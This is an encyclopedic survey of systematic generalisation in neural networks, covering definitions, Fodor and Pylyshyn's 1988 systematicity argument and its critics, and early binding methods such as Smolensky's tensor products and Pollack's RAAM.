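# Systematic generalisation in machine learning: what it means and how it has been pursued, 1988 to 2026

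## What systematic generalisation is

Systematic generalisation is the ability to deal correctly with new combinations of familiar parts. People do this all the time without noticing. Someone who can follow "put the cup on the shelf" and "put the book on the table" can also follow "put the book on the shelf". Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since 1988 about whether neural networks, the learning systems behind most current AI, can generalise in this way, and a good part of the argument has been about what would count as doing so.

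In an example from Li's (2022) *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, a model learns from pictures of blue rectangles and green triangles, each with its correct description. The model is then tested on a picture of a blue triangle. The training pictures included blue shapes and triangles, but no blue triangles. If the model generalises systematically, it outputs "blue triangle".

A model learns from the pictures in the training set, and researchers check the result on the pictures in the test set, which they keep out of training. In machine learning, researchers usually make both sets by shuffling one collection of labelled pictures and setting aside a fraction, such as a tenth, for testing. The test pictures are then new to the model but similar in kind to the training pictures. Statisticians describe the collection by a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every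 possible example. Test examples are in distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training examples, and out of distribution otherwise.

Suppose that blue rectangles and green triangles are equally common in training. The training distribution then looks like this:

| | Rectangle | Triangle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Green | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

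The totals show that half of all training pictures contain something blue and half contain a triangle, so both parts count as familiar. But a blue triangle has probability zero, so more data from the same source would not include one. Researchers call the blue triangle a held-out combination.

Training lowers the average error over the training examples. Blue triangles don't affect that average because none of the examples contain one. A model that labels every blue triangle "green triangle" can therefore still score perfectly in training and on any in-distribution test.

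Taken literally, the example is also a slightly unfair test. With only two kinds of picture, colour and shape always go together, so the rule "say rectangle whenever there is blue" fits the training set perfectly. A fairer version would add blue circles and red triangles to the training set, so that blue no longer determines the shape, but still leave out the blue triangle.

### Networks, lookup tables and rules

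A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which scales the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out a value that depends on the sum. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described the weights as such a network's only form of memory. This is still a good way to think of them, because everything the network retains from training is stored in its weights. The weights usually start out random. The network receives a training example and produces an output, and a procedure called backpropagation works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have brought that output closer to the correct one. Every weight then moves a little in the better direction, and the cycle repeats many times,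 without anyone telling the network that colour and shape are separate things.

A trained network may have learned the equivalent of a lookup table, which lists inputs with the right output beside each, or a rule, which works out the output from the parts of the input and so covers inputs that nobody listed. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain the difference with a toy language that they take from the philosopher Gareth Evans. It has ten names and ten predicates (words like "sleeps"), and every sentence joins one name to one predicate, which makes 100 sentences. Within those 100 sentences, a speaker who had memorised each meaning separately would behave identically to one who had learned twenty word meanings and one rule for joining them.

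The difference between the two speakers shows when both learn a new name from a single sentence. The first speaker's list grows to 101 entries. The second speaker can use the name with all ten predicates, forming nine sentences they have never met. Tests of systematic generalisation in machine learning work in much the same way, with a network in place of the speaker.

Fodor and Pylyshyn used a phrase book as their example of a lookup table. A traveller can memorise the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry in a phrase book without learning the rest. This never happens to native speakers. Networks may be like the traveller, or they may fall somewhere in between, getting combinations that resemble their training right and others wrong.

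### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

Much of the vocabulary for all this comes from the study of language, and researchers do not always keep the terms apart.

The principle of compositionality is that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with its structure, determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) treats it as a basic assumption of most current work on meaning. "Brown cow" is a simple case, since a thing is a brown cow exactly when it is brown and a cow. "Kicked the bucket", in the sense of "died", is an exception, because neither "kicked" nor "bucket" has its usual meaning there.

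Calling a language compositional rules out very little until somebody specifies its parts and what they mean. The principle does not settle what the parts are. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one can treat a frozen phrase such as "a lot of" as a single unit. The mathematician Wlodek Zadrozny also proved in 1994 that one can recode any assignment of meanings as a compositional one, provided that one may choose new and sufficiently abstract meanings for the parts.

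Systematicity, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, means that a speaker's ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. Vocabulary is not systematic in this way, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is. Even within grammar, it is unclear how far the pattern extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch" and "without an hour", and it is not obvious that the last two phrases mean anything.

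*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that compositional representations permit systematic recombination but do not guarantee it. For example, one could write a program that assembles sentences from words but allows only "John" to come first. It could build "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that such systems are possible but note that the restriction makes the grammar more complicated, so someone would have to add it deliberately.

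Productivity is the ability to handle unboundedly many expressions with finite means. This is an idealisation, since no one ever utters more than finitely many sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted it because people cope with harder sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit comes from memory and attention rather than knowledge of the language. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, distinguishes productivity, which extends a rule to any depth of nesting, from systematicity, which swaps roles at the same depth.

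Systematicity and productivity can each exist without the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a language with exactly four sentences, each relating *a* or *b* to *a* or *b*. Speakers who have all four are as systematic as they could be, but not productive at all. Conversely, a system that handled "John is tall", "John is very tall", "John is very very tall" and so on without end, but nothing about anyone else, would be productive in a limited sense and have hardly any systematicity.

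In machine learning, the usual test of productivity uses inputs or outputs longer than any in training. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) object to using it as the test of systematic generalisation, because a model can recombine parts systematically within the range of lengths it trained on. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) note in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that a sentence longer than any in training must also put at least one word in a position it has not occupied before. A failure on long sentences may therefore come from the length or from the unfamiliar position, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

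Vegner and colleagues also distinguish behavioural systematicity, a pattern in what a system does, from representational systematicity, a property of the internal states that produce the behaviour. The distinction is needed because a system that only lists the four sentences of the four-sentence language behaves perfectly systematically without any internal structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about internal states, but nearly all the tests in machine learning measure behaviour.

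### A disputed definition

Li defines systematic generalisation as handling unseen examples correctly by recombining seen ones. Li classes it as a kind of out-of-distribution generalisation, in which the test inputs have zero probability in training, and says that language researchers mostly call it compositional generalisation. Li's usage is close to the standard one in machine learning.

*Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) turns the idea into two conditions. Write A for the parts, or atoms, and C for their combinations, or compounds. Then

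P(A | training) = P(A | test), and C(training) ∩ C(test) = ∅.

This means that each part is as frequent in the test set as in the training set, and no combination occurs in both. A test set of only blue triangles would break the first condition, since blue appears in half of the training pictures but all of the test pictures. A test set split evenly between blue triangles and green rectangles would satisfy both conditions. But the same work also lists handling unseen symbols and new logical rules as kinds of compositional generalisation, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the parts be familiar.

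Researchers disagree even about whether the blue triangle is out of distribution. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, observe that the answer depends on which aspects of the distribution one considers. They follow Robert Hadley, who graded systematicity by how far test sentences put words into positions where they never appeared in training. If every word has already appeared in every position it can take, Wold and colleagues regard a new sentence as essentially in distribution, even if the combination of words is new. By that standard, a blue triangle is not much of a challenge once training has included several blue shapes and triangles in several colours. Li would still call it out of distribution, because its probability in training was zero. Both descriptions are correct, so a reader who sees "out-of-distribution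 generalisation" in a paper's title has to check which one the experimenters meant.

Wei's definition is much more demanding. It covers structural generalisation, the part of compositional generalisation that concerns how expressions fit together. A system has this ability only if it correctly evaluates every expression that a finite set of operations can build, at any depth. No finite test could confirm that. Wei points out that an ordinary compiler, with rules written by a programmer, satisfies the definition perfectly. But the compiler has not generalised from anything. For Wei, the interesting question is whether the ability can emerge from finite data.

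The definition that comes closest to a consensus is one of "compositional behaviour", which McCurdy and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing to rate in a 2024 survey. It concerns inputs that people regard as made up of parts. If a model gives correct outputs for the parts, alone or in other combinations, it must also give a correct output for the whole. Agreement was high, according to Wold and colleagues. McCurdy and colleagues deliberately left learning out of the definition, so it applies to a model whatever its training data contained. It therefore also does not distinguish a model that was trained on an input from one that learned to handle that input from other examples.

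Vegner and colleagues object that this makes systematicity "indeterminable". A network that correctly describes a blue triangle, as well as blue rectangles and green triangles, would pass, but if blue triangles were in its training set, it may have stored the answer, so the correct output is no evidence that it recombined anything. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because a part that the network gets right in one context may never have appeared in any other context during training. Vegner and colleagues argue that no one can judge whether a model recombined parts unless someone specifies those parts and the contexts in which they appeared in training.

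This criticism is a little harsh on the definition, since someone who only wants a model that works may reasonably not care how it came to work, and "compositional behaviour" is a fair name for what that person wants. But it seems plainly right about systematic generalisation. Wold and colleagues likewise say that ordinary benchmarks can assess compositional behaviour, whereas assessing compositional generalisation requires information about the distribution that the model generalises from. That information is generally unavailable for real-world text, so studies of systematicity tend to use small artificial languages, in which the experimenters generate every sentence and know exactly which ones they left out.

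## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument of 1988 and the replies to it

In the 1980s most theories in cognitive science modelled the mind on the digital computer, and Fodor and Pylyshyn called these theories classical. A classical architecture builds complex expressions out of simpler symbols and processes these expressions according to their form. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is a machine whose only rule is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") appears on its tape. The rule turns A&B into A. It also turns (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F) into (A∨B∨C), because the machine only has to find the "&" and copy whatever is to the left of it.

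A network can get from A&B to A without any such rule. It needs a unit that stands for A&B, another for A, and a connection through which the first activates the second. Unlike the expression on the tape, the A&B unit does not contain A as a part. The two machines look alike in a diagram because the unit is labelled "A&B", but the label is only for the reader and has no effect on how the network runs.

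Connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of this general kind, became popular again around 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published a two-volume collection on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes some of the networks that impressed people at the time. One, by Rumelhart and McClelland, learned the past tenses of 460 English verbs in about 200 rounds of training, and while learning it made mistakes like "broked", much as children do. Another, NETtalk, learned to read English text aloud. Nobody had given either network a rule of grammar or pronunciation. Some researchers hoped that psychology could now do without symbols and rules, and Fodor and Pylyshyn set out to show that it could not.

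### The argument

Both camps held that the mind contains representations, internal states that stand for things in the world. They disagreed about whether those states are built out of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's case comes to this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A classical architecture explains why. The representation of "John loves the girl" contains representations of John, of loving and of the girl, and the same parts and rules also give "the girl loves John".
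3. A connectionist architecture does not explain it, because nothing in such an architecture requires a network that can represent one of these thoughts to be able to represent the other.
4. A network can run a classical system, as computer hardware runs a program, but then the classical system does the explaining and the network merely implements it.
5. Connectionism therefore either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to classical theories.

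Martínez-Manrique points out in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism* that these claims are of different kinds. The claim that systematicity pervades cognition is empirical, and observations of people and animals could refute it. But observations alone will not settle whether only representations with parts can plausibly explain systematicity, because that is a claim about explanation.

To support their empirical claim that thought is systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn began with the systematicity of language. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, they argued, then thought must be systematic too. They expected the same of animals, because otherwise some animals could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They called minds with such gaps "punctate"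 and claimed that they don't occur.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought the argument from productivity was sound, but connectionists rejected its premise that people's linguistic capacity is unbounded. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow, as a sign that no unbounded machinery underlies human grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow sentences like those in "The House That Jack Built", about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat and so on, although the grammar sets no limit on their length. Arguing from systematicity instead let them avoid this dispute, because systematicity concerns short sentences that people do understand.

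Fodor and Pylyshyn returned to inference to show that a network can have gaps in its abilities. If its P&Q&R unit is connected to its P unit but its P&Q unit is not, it will infer P from P&Q&R but not from P&Q. One could also wire up a mind that simplifies premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or one that simplifies only premises it acquired on a Tuesday. They argued that human minds do not have such gaps, and that connectionist theory did not explain why.

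An obvious repair is to give the network units for people in roles, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn had two objections. Suppose that the network believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. Its active units are

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient},

and exactly the same units would be active if it believed that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. More specific units, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would separate the two beliefs, but the network would then need roughly as many units as the language has sentences. The other objection is that John-agent and John-patient are simply two different units. A network could have either without the other, so the gaps remain possible.

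A connectionist could also choose to build only networks that have a unit for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that this would produce systematic networks, but argued that it would not explain how nature produces only systematic minds. They knew of no mechanism other than a classical architecture that could ensure this.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as a theory of how the brain implements a symbolic architecture. A conventional computer is also a network of electrical elements that pass activity along and switch at thresholds, but nobody explains its programs in those terms. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that several attractions of networks, such as their tolerance of damage, belonged to this lower level and had no bearing on the architecture of the mind. Connectionists had promised a new theory of the mind, but on this view they would have had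 only a theory of how the brain implements that architecture.

Some connectionists denied that they had given up representations with parts. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that researchers had made numerous attempts to build structured representations in networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of at least one such attempt, a network by the computer scientist David Touretzky that reproduced some standard tools of symbolic programming, and they counted it as an implementation of a classical system. The dispute therefore became about whether a network could have structured representations without implementing a classical system.

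### A list with no gaps

The four-sentence language of Goodale and Mascarenhas shows that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is not a prediction that networks will get things wrong. The language has one relation, R, and its sentences are aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb.

If speakers store the four sentences as a list, each sentence can be on the list or missing from it independently of the others. There are then 2⁴ = 16 possible kinds of speaker, from one who knows none of the sentences to one who knows all four. If speakers instead follow a rule that a sentence is any name they know, then R, then any name they know, what they can say depends only on their vocabulary.

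| Names the speaker knows | Sentences the rule allows |
|---|---|
| Neither | None |
| *a* | aRa |
| *b* | bRb |
| *a* and *b* | aRa, aRb, bRa, bRb |

The rule allows four of the sixteen possible kinds of speaker and excludes the rest, including everyone who knows aRb but not bRa. It therefore predicts that every speaker who knows aRb knows all four sentences. If a survey found this, it would be a remarkable coincidence on the list theory, because only one of the eight possible lists that contain aRb contains all four sentences.

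The gap between the number of possible lists and the number of possible vocabularies widens as the language grows. With ten names there are 100 sentences and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists, but only 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible vocabularies.

A speaker who has memorised every sentence of a four-sentence language makes no mistakes in it. Goodale and Mascarenhas even suggest that a list is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language. But storing the sentences as a list does not explain why the list is complete. A single network with a perfect score therefore does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why no mind knows only three of the four sentences.

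However, a complete list could have a cause outside the speaker's head. If everyone learned from the same four-sentence primer, everyone would know all four sentences, whether or not they had a rule. The rule would explain the pattern neatly, but that doesn't show that speakers have it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, a reply in the journal *Minds and Machines*, calls the 1988 argument an invalid inference to the best explanation.

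### Does the argument condemn too much?

The philosopher Chalmers (1993) objects in *Connectionism and compositionality* that the argument would count against every network, including the ones that Fodor and Pylyshyn approved of. They examined a small network with one unit for each idea, found no structure in its representations, and added that spreading each idea over many units changes nothing. Those two cases cover all networks, yet everyone agrees that a network can implement a classical machine and so be as systematic as one likes. Chalmers compares the argument to a scientist's proof that life cannot arise on any planet. When reminded of the Earth, the scientist replies that she has proved that life exists only there. But her proof never mentioned any special feature of the Earth, so she should conclude that it contains a mistake.

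Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer the objection that their argument also rules out networks that implement classical machines. They were targeting networks whose units, or groups of units, are themselves the mind's representations. In a network that implements a classical machine, the representations are instead the expressions on the machine's simulated tape, and those have parts. This seems to exempt classical implementations, but it also limits the argument to networks whose representations have no usable parts. Someone must then show that all other networks are implementations of classical machines. Chalmers predicted that any revision that exempted classical implementations would probably exempt other networks too.

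Chalmers had in mind networks that use distributed representations, which represent each idea as a pattern of activity over many units. If John, loves and the girl each have a single fixed unit, switching on those three units gives the same result whoever loves whom. A pattern that represents John, however, can change with his role in the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a pattern spread over many units may still have no meaningful parts. This is true, but Chalmers points out that it doesn't mean all such patterns lack them.

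Chalmers backed this up with an experiment on active sentences like "John loves Michael" and their passive counterparts, like "Michael is loved by John". With five choices each for the subject, verb and object, there were 125 sentences of each form. One network learned to compress every sentence into a pattern over 13 units, from which it could recover the words. A second network learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, and the reverse conversion was also perfect.

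The second network never decoded a sentence into words. A classical system would have had to find the subject and the object before swapping them, so Chalmers concluded that a network can be sensitive to structure without implementing a classical system.

The experiment is weaker evidence of generalisation than its scores suggest. The compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, including the ones in the test, so only the conversion was new. The converting network had trained on 60 per cent of the possible pairs, and with 75 random pairs each word would have appeared about 15 times in each position. Chalmers said that this was not a model of how people learn, since people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences. He wanted only to show that such a network can exist.

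Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin had already answered proposals of this sort in a 1990 paper that Chalmers quotes. They accepted that one could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but objected that one could just as well wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represents the last of the Mohicans. In their view, connectionists had to explain how systematicity could be a law of nature, and showing that it was possible did not do that.

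Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. The question is whether a system would still become systematic if it grew up in different surroundings. A full connectionist explanation would therefore need both a property that makes networks systematic and an account of how networks reliably acquire it during development. He thought connectionists had found the property but admitted that they had no account of development. This was a significant concession, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked how nature reliably produces systematic minds.

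His reply to the charge of "mere implementation" was stronger. He imagined two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that their theories must either ignore conditioning, and so be defective, or account for it, and so merely implement behaviourism. The behaviourists' argument fails because conditioning is only one of the things that minds do. Similarly, a network that handled sentences classically might still explain perception, memory and motor control in ways that don't depend on classical theory.

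### Symbol systems with gaps

The demand for a law of nature caused trouble for classical theories as well. In *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, Hadley (1996) asked how a classical architecture guarantees systematicity, an argument he published again in a journal the next year. Fodor and McLaughlin's answer was that one cannot represent aRb without having representations of *a*, R and *b*, which are all the parts that bRa requires. But the system also needs procedures that put the parts together in the other order, and the classical architecture as such does not supply them. A program that allows only "John" to come first, for example, has every part of "Mary loves John" but cannot assemble it. The philosophers Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Matthews made similar objections in 1997, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

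Hadley concluded that classicists and connectionists are in the same position. Classical symbols need the right procedures to produce systematicity, and distributed patterns need the right weights. Natural selection could have supplied either the procedures or the weights. Once these are in place, the system behaves systematically as a matter of natural law, but neither architecture guarantees systematicity without them.

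Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a weaker version of the classical claim. They say that symbol systems are systematic "by default", because leaving a gap in what a grammar covers makes the grammar more complicated. This is an advantage over a list, which is no more complicated with a gap than without one. But a default does not guarantee systematicity. It explains why minds are systematic only if something, such as learning or evolution, makes them prefer simple rules, and the classical architecture does not itself include that preference.

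Steven Phillips and William Wilson found the appeal to defaults unsatisfying and tried to get the necessity back. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, their proposal of 2014 uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the maps between them, to pin down which symbolic theories really must be systematic. The simplest construction of this kind is the product. A set S is a product of the names {*a*, *b*} with themselves if it comes with two maps, *first* and *second*, such that

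for every set Z and every pair of maps f, g from Z to {*a*, *b*}, there is exactly one map u from Z to S with *first*(u(z)) = f(z) and *second*(u(z)) = g(z) for all z in Z.

In the four-sentence language, *first* picks out the name before R and *second* the name after it. The set {aRa, aRb, bRb} fails the condition. Suppose Z has a single element, which f sends to *b* and g sends to *a*. Then u would have to send that element to bRa, which is missing. A set with two separate copies of bRa would also fail, because there would be two choices for u. Only a set containing each of the four combinations exactly once meets the condition.

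A mind that builds its thoughts as products therefore cannot have gaps, which is a stronger result than having none by default. But the theorem doesn't explain why a brain should build products. The condition "exactly one for every pair" already includes the completeness that needed explaining, so a critic can ask the same question about products that Hadley asked about classical procedures.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that classical architectures, like networks, cannot meet the demand to explain systematicity as a law of nature. Saving the objection to networks would require a weaker demand that classical systems meet and networks do not. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet made a convincing case for one.

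### How systematic are people?

All of this assumes that human thought is systematic. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists declined the challenge because they considered the supposed regularities spurious. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves admitted they were unsure exactly how systematic natural languages are. They were more confident about animal thought. They granted that the question was empirical, but considered the general systematicity of animal thought as secure as any factual assumption in the field.

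The examples with John and the girl are persuasive, but they favour the argument because both John and the girl can love and be loved. Hadley considers "Kim sees a tree". It is far from clear that everyone who can believe this can also believe that a tree sees Kim. He thinks people can at least understand the reversed sentence, perhaps by imagining a cartoon, so he limits the claim to understanding and thinking.

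The claim that inference is systematic is more open to doubt. Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples are all very easy, such as concluding from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store. Hadley was unsure whether they would make the same claim about inferring "if not Q then not P" from "if P then Q". He also reports that Tim van Gelder and Lars Niklasson questioned in 1994 whether people reason systematically at all.

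Fodor and Pylyshyn cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding that children never pass through a stage at which they treat noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. Hadley, however, cites work by David Ingram as substantial evidence that children lack the stronger forms of systematicity when they begin to learn a language. If Ingram is right, people acquire some of their systematicity, and a theory in which the mind's architecture guarantees it from the start predicts more systematicity than children have at first.

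Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, doubted whether words keep the same meaning from one sentence to the next. A network that derived the meaning of "coffee" by comparing "can with coffee" and "can without coffee" would get a different result if it compared "tree with coffee" and "tree without coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something different each time, the conclusion would not follow. Saying that the meanings are merely similar would not help, unless one can specify a kind of similarity that keeps such inferences valid. This is a good reply for "slower than", but it doesn't show that the meaning of every word is as stable.

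Kent Johnson raised the most sweeping doubt in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument as the claim that careful definitions of systematicity make it either trivial or false. The phrase "within a watch" illustrates the difficulty. If systematicity means that people understand every rearrangement of a phrase they know, this example seems to refute it. If it covers only the rearrangements that make sense to people, it may amount only to the trivial claim that people understand what they understand.

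Even patchy systematicity is far more order than a list would lead us to expect. But the doubts change what a good theory should predict. Hadley notes that some connectionists, including van Gelder and Niklasson, found classical explanations too simple because they miss the small ways in which people depart from perfect systematicity. On that view, a good model of a person should have gaps too.

### What the two sides agreed on

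Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, and their advice to connectionists assumed as much. Some of their opponents, in turn, accepted that systematicity needed explaining. Smolensky rejected their conclusion about connectionism but, as Goodale and Mascarenhas report, fully accepted that symbol systems are systematic with essentially no extra work, while making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity.

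Smolensky accepted that systematicity follows easily from the classical theory, but he did not think this explained it. In a passage from 1994 that Hadley quotes, he says that the theory gets systematicity "by assuming it". Hadley finds this too harsh, because classical theorists had at least sketched the procedures that would produce it. Still, Smolensky's two views are consistent. A theory that starts with symbols that can move freely between positions needs little more to produce systematicity, but it has not explained where such symbols come from in a brain made of neurons. Smolensky set out to build them from patterns of activity, using a mathematical operation called the tensor product to attach each symbol to its role.

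## Representing variables and structure in neural networks, 1990 to 2003

Suppose a network has four units, one each for John, Mary, the lover and the loved. All four are active both when John loves Mary and when Mary loves John, so their activity doesn't show who loves whom. This is the binding problem. It also arises in vision, where units for red, blue, triangle and square respond the same way to a red triangle beside a blue square as to a blue triangle beside a red square.

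Conventional computer programs avoid the problem by using variables. A variable is a placeholder that can take different values, and attaching a value to it is called variable binding. Li gives the example "X barks if X is a dog". This one rule covers every dog because X can be bound to any of them, whereas a network without variable binding needs a separate rule for each dog and has none for a dog that was not in its training data.

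Many early networks solved the binding problem by reserving a separate group of units for each role, but this did little for systematic generalisation. As Smolensky (1990) describes in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, NETtalk, which learned to read English aloud, took in seven letters at a time, each through its own group of units. This keeps the letters in order, but each group has its own connections, so what the network learns about a "b" in third place doesn't help it with a "b" in fourth place. Phillips (1994), in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, concluded that such networks must in general be trained on every item in every position.

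### Three programmes

Li divides the connectionists of the period into three camps. Eliminative connectionists wanted to do without symbols, and their best-known model was Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. Implementational connectionists built symbol processors out of network units, as David Touretzky did in BoltzCONS. Hybrid systems combined the two approaches, typically by joining a network to a rule-based program.

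*How Limited Systematicity Emerges* (O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, 2014) reports that few connectionists were enthusiastic about using neural networks to implement symbolic systems. Smolensky thought that a network that merely implemented a symbolic system might run faster and survive damage better, but would be just as brittle as the original. Still, implementation could teach researchers something about the symbolic theory. According to O'Reilly and colleagues, when Christian Lebiere and John Anderson rebuilt ACT-R, a symbolic theory of the mind, from standard network parts in 1993, they had to drop several features that looked implausible for neurons, such as memory items that contained whole lists.

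Smolensky's own method is hard to classify. Li lists it with the hybrid methods, but Smolensky wanted networks to use symbolic structure without becoming symbolic machines.

### Tensor products

Smolensky described a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved. Each filler and each role has a vector, a list of numbers giving the activity of a group of units. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The resulting table of products is the tensor product f ⊗ r, and a further group of "binding units" holds it, with one unit per product. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

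T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ.

Vectors of two numbers are enough for an example. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the two roles be the lover (0.6, 0.8) and the loved (0.8, −0.6). The verb needs no vector of its own because the roles imply it.

| | 1st of filler × 1st of role | 1st × 2nd | 2nd × 1st | 2nd × 2nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary ⊗ loved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
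| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| For comparison: "Mary loves John" | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

The network keeps only the four sums, and they differ between the two sentences. To find out who the lover is, one multiplies the sums by the lover's vector:

(3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (1, 2), which is John.

Multiplying by (0.8, −0.6) instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary. Smolensky called this step unbinding. It returns the sum of the fillers in the structure, each multiplied by the overlap (the dot product) between its role's vector and the vector used to unbind. The lover's vector has an overlap of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 with itself and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 with the vector for the loved, so unbinding with it multiplies John by 1 and Mary by 0, leaving only John. Vectors with zero overlap are called orthogonal.

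If the roles are not orthogonal, the fillers interfere. Suppose the lover role is (1, 0) and the loved role is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. Asking for the lover now gives John plus 0.6 times Mary, which is (2.8, 2.6). This point is closer to Mary's vector than to John's, so choosing the nearest name would give the wrong answer.

Smolensky showed that one can remove the interference completely if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an unbinding vector, whose overlap is 1 with that role and 0 with the others. For the lover in this example it is (1, −0.75), and it recovers John exactly. But these unbinding vectors have to be computed, and role vectors of two numbers can support only two such roles.

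With more roles than that, errors increase gradually. Smolensky calculated that the average interference between two random role vectors of length 1 over N units shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The expected interference becomes as strong as the correct answer at about 1 + √(π(N − 1)/2) bindings, or 13 for 100 role units. He considered this estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of all the errors, although positive and negative errors partly cancel.

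The binding problem returns when the network has to hold two sentences at once. Adding the table for "John loves Mary" to the one for "Bill loves Sally" gives the same sums as adding "John loves Sally" to "Bill loves Mary". Smolensky noticed the same thing with pairs of letters, where *ab* and *cd* together have the same representation as *ad* and *cb*. One remedy is to use more specific roles, so that John fills the role "lover of Mary". That role is itself a tensor product of Mary and the lover role, so the table for the sentence becomes a cube of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers.

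Nesting also makes the representation larger. One can represent "Bill knows that John loves Mary" by binding the whole table for "John loves Mary" to the role of the thing known, but this multiplies the table's size again. If every vector has ten numbers, a single binding takes 100 units, a binding inside another takes 1,000, and five levels take a million. One could instead give each position in the sentence's tree its own role vector, but the number of positions also grows exponentially with depth.

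### Pollack's compressed trees

Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM) keeps its representations the same size by learning to compress them. Pollack raised the problem of representing data structures in networks in 1987, a year before Fodor and Pylyshyn's article.

In its simplest form, a RAAM takes in two patterns of, say, 20 units each, compresses them into a middle layer of 20 units, and is trained by backpropagation to reproduce both patterns at its output. The pattern in the middle layer is then a code for the pair, and because it is the same size as each input, it can itself be used as an input. To store "John loves Mary", the network compresses "loves" and "Mary" into a code and then compresses "John" with that code. The output half of the network unpacks the result in reverse order.

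Any error in the first unpacking carries over into the next, and there must be a way to detect when a pattern is a word and needs no further unpacking. Steedman, in *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language*, also warns that a RAAM only stores trees it is given and should not be mistaken for a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence. He adds that RAAMs are slow to train and perform badly on larger problems.

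In Chalmers's experiment on active and passive sentences, a RAAM compressed three patterns at a time, and a second network converted the resulting codes. The perfect scores depended on training the RAAM on every sentence. When Chalmers trained it on a random sample instead, it generalised only to a limited extent.

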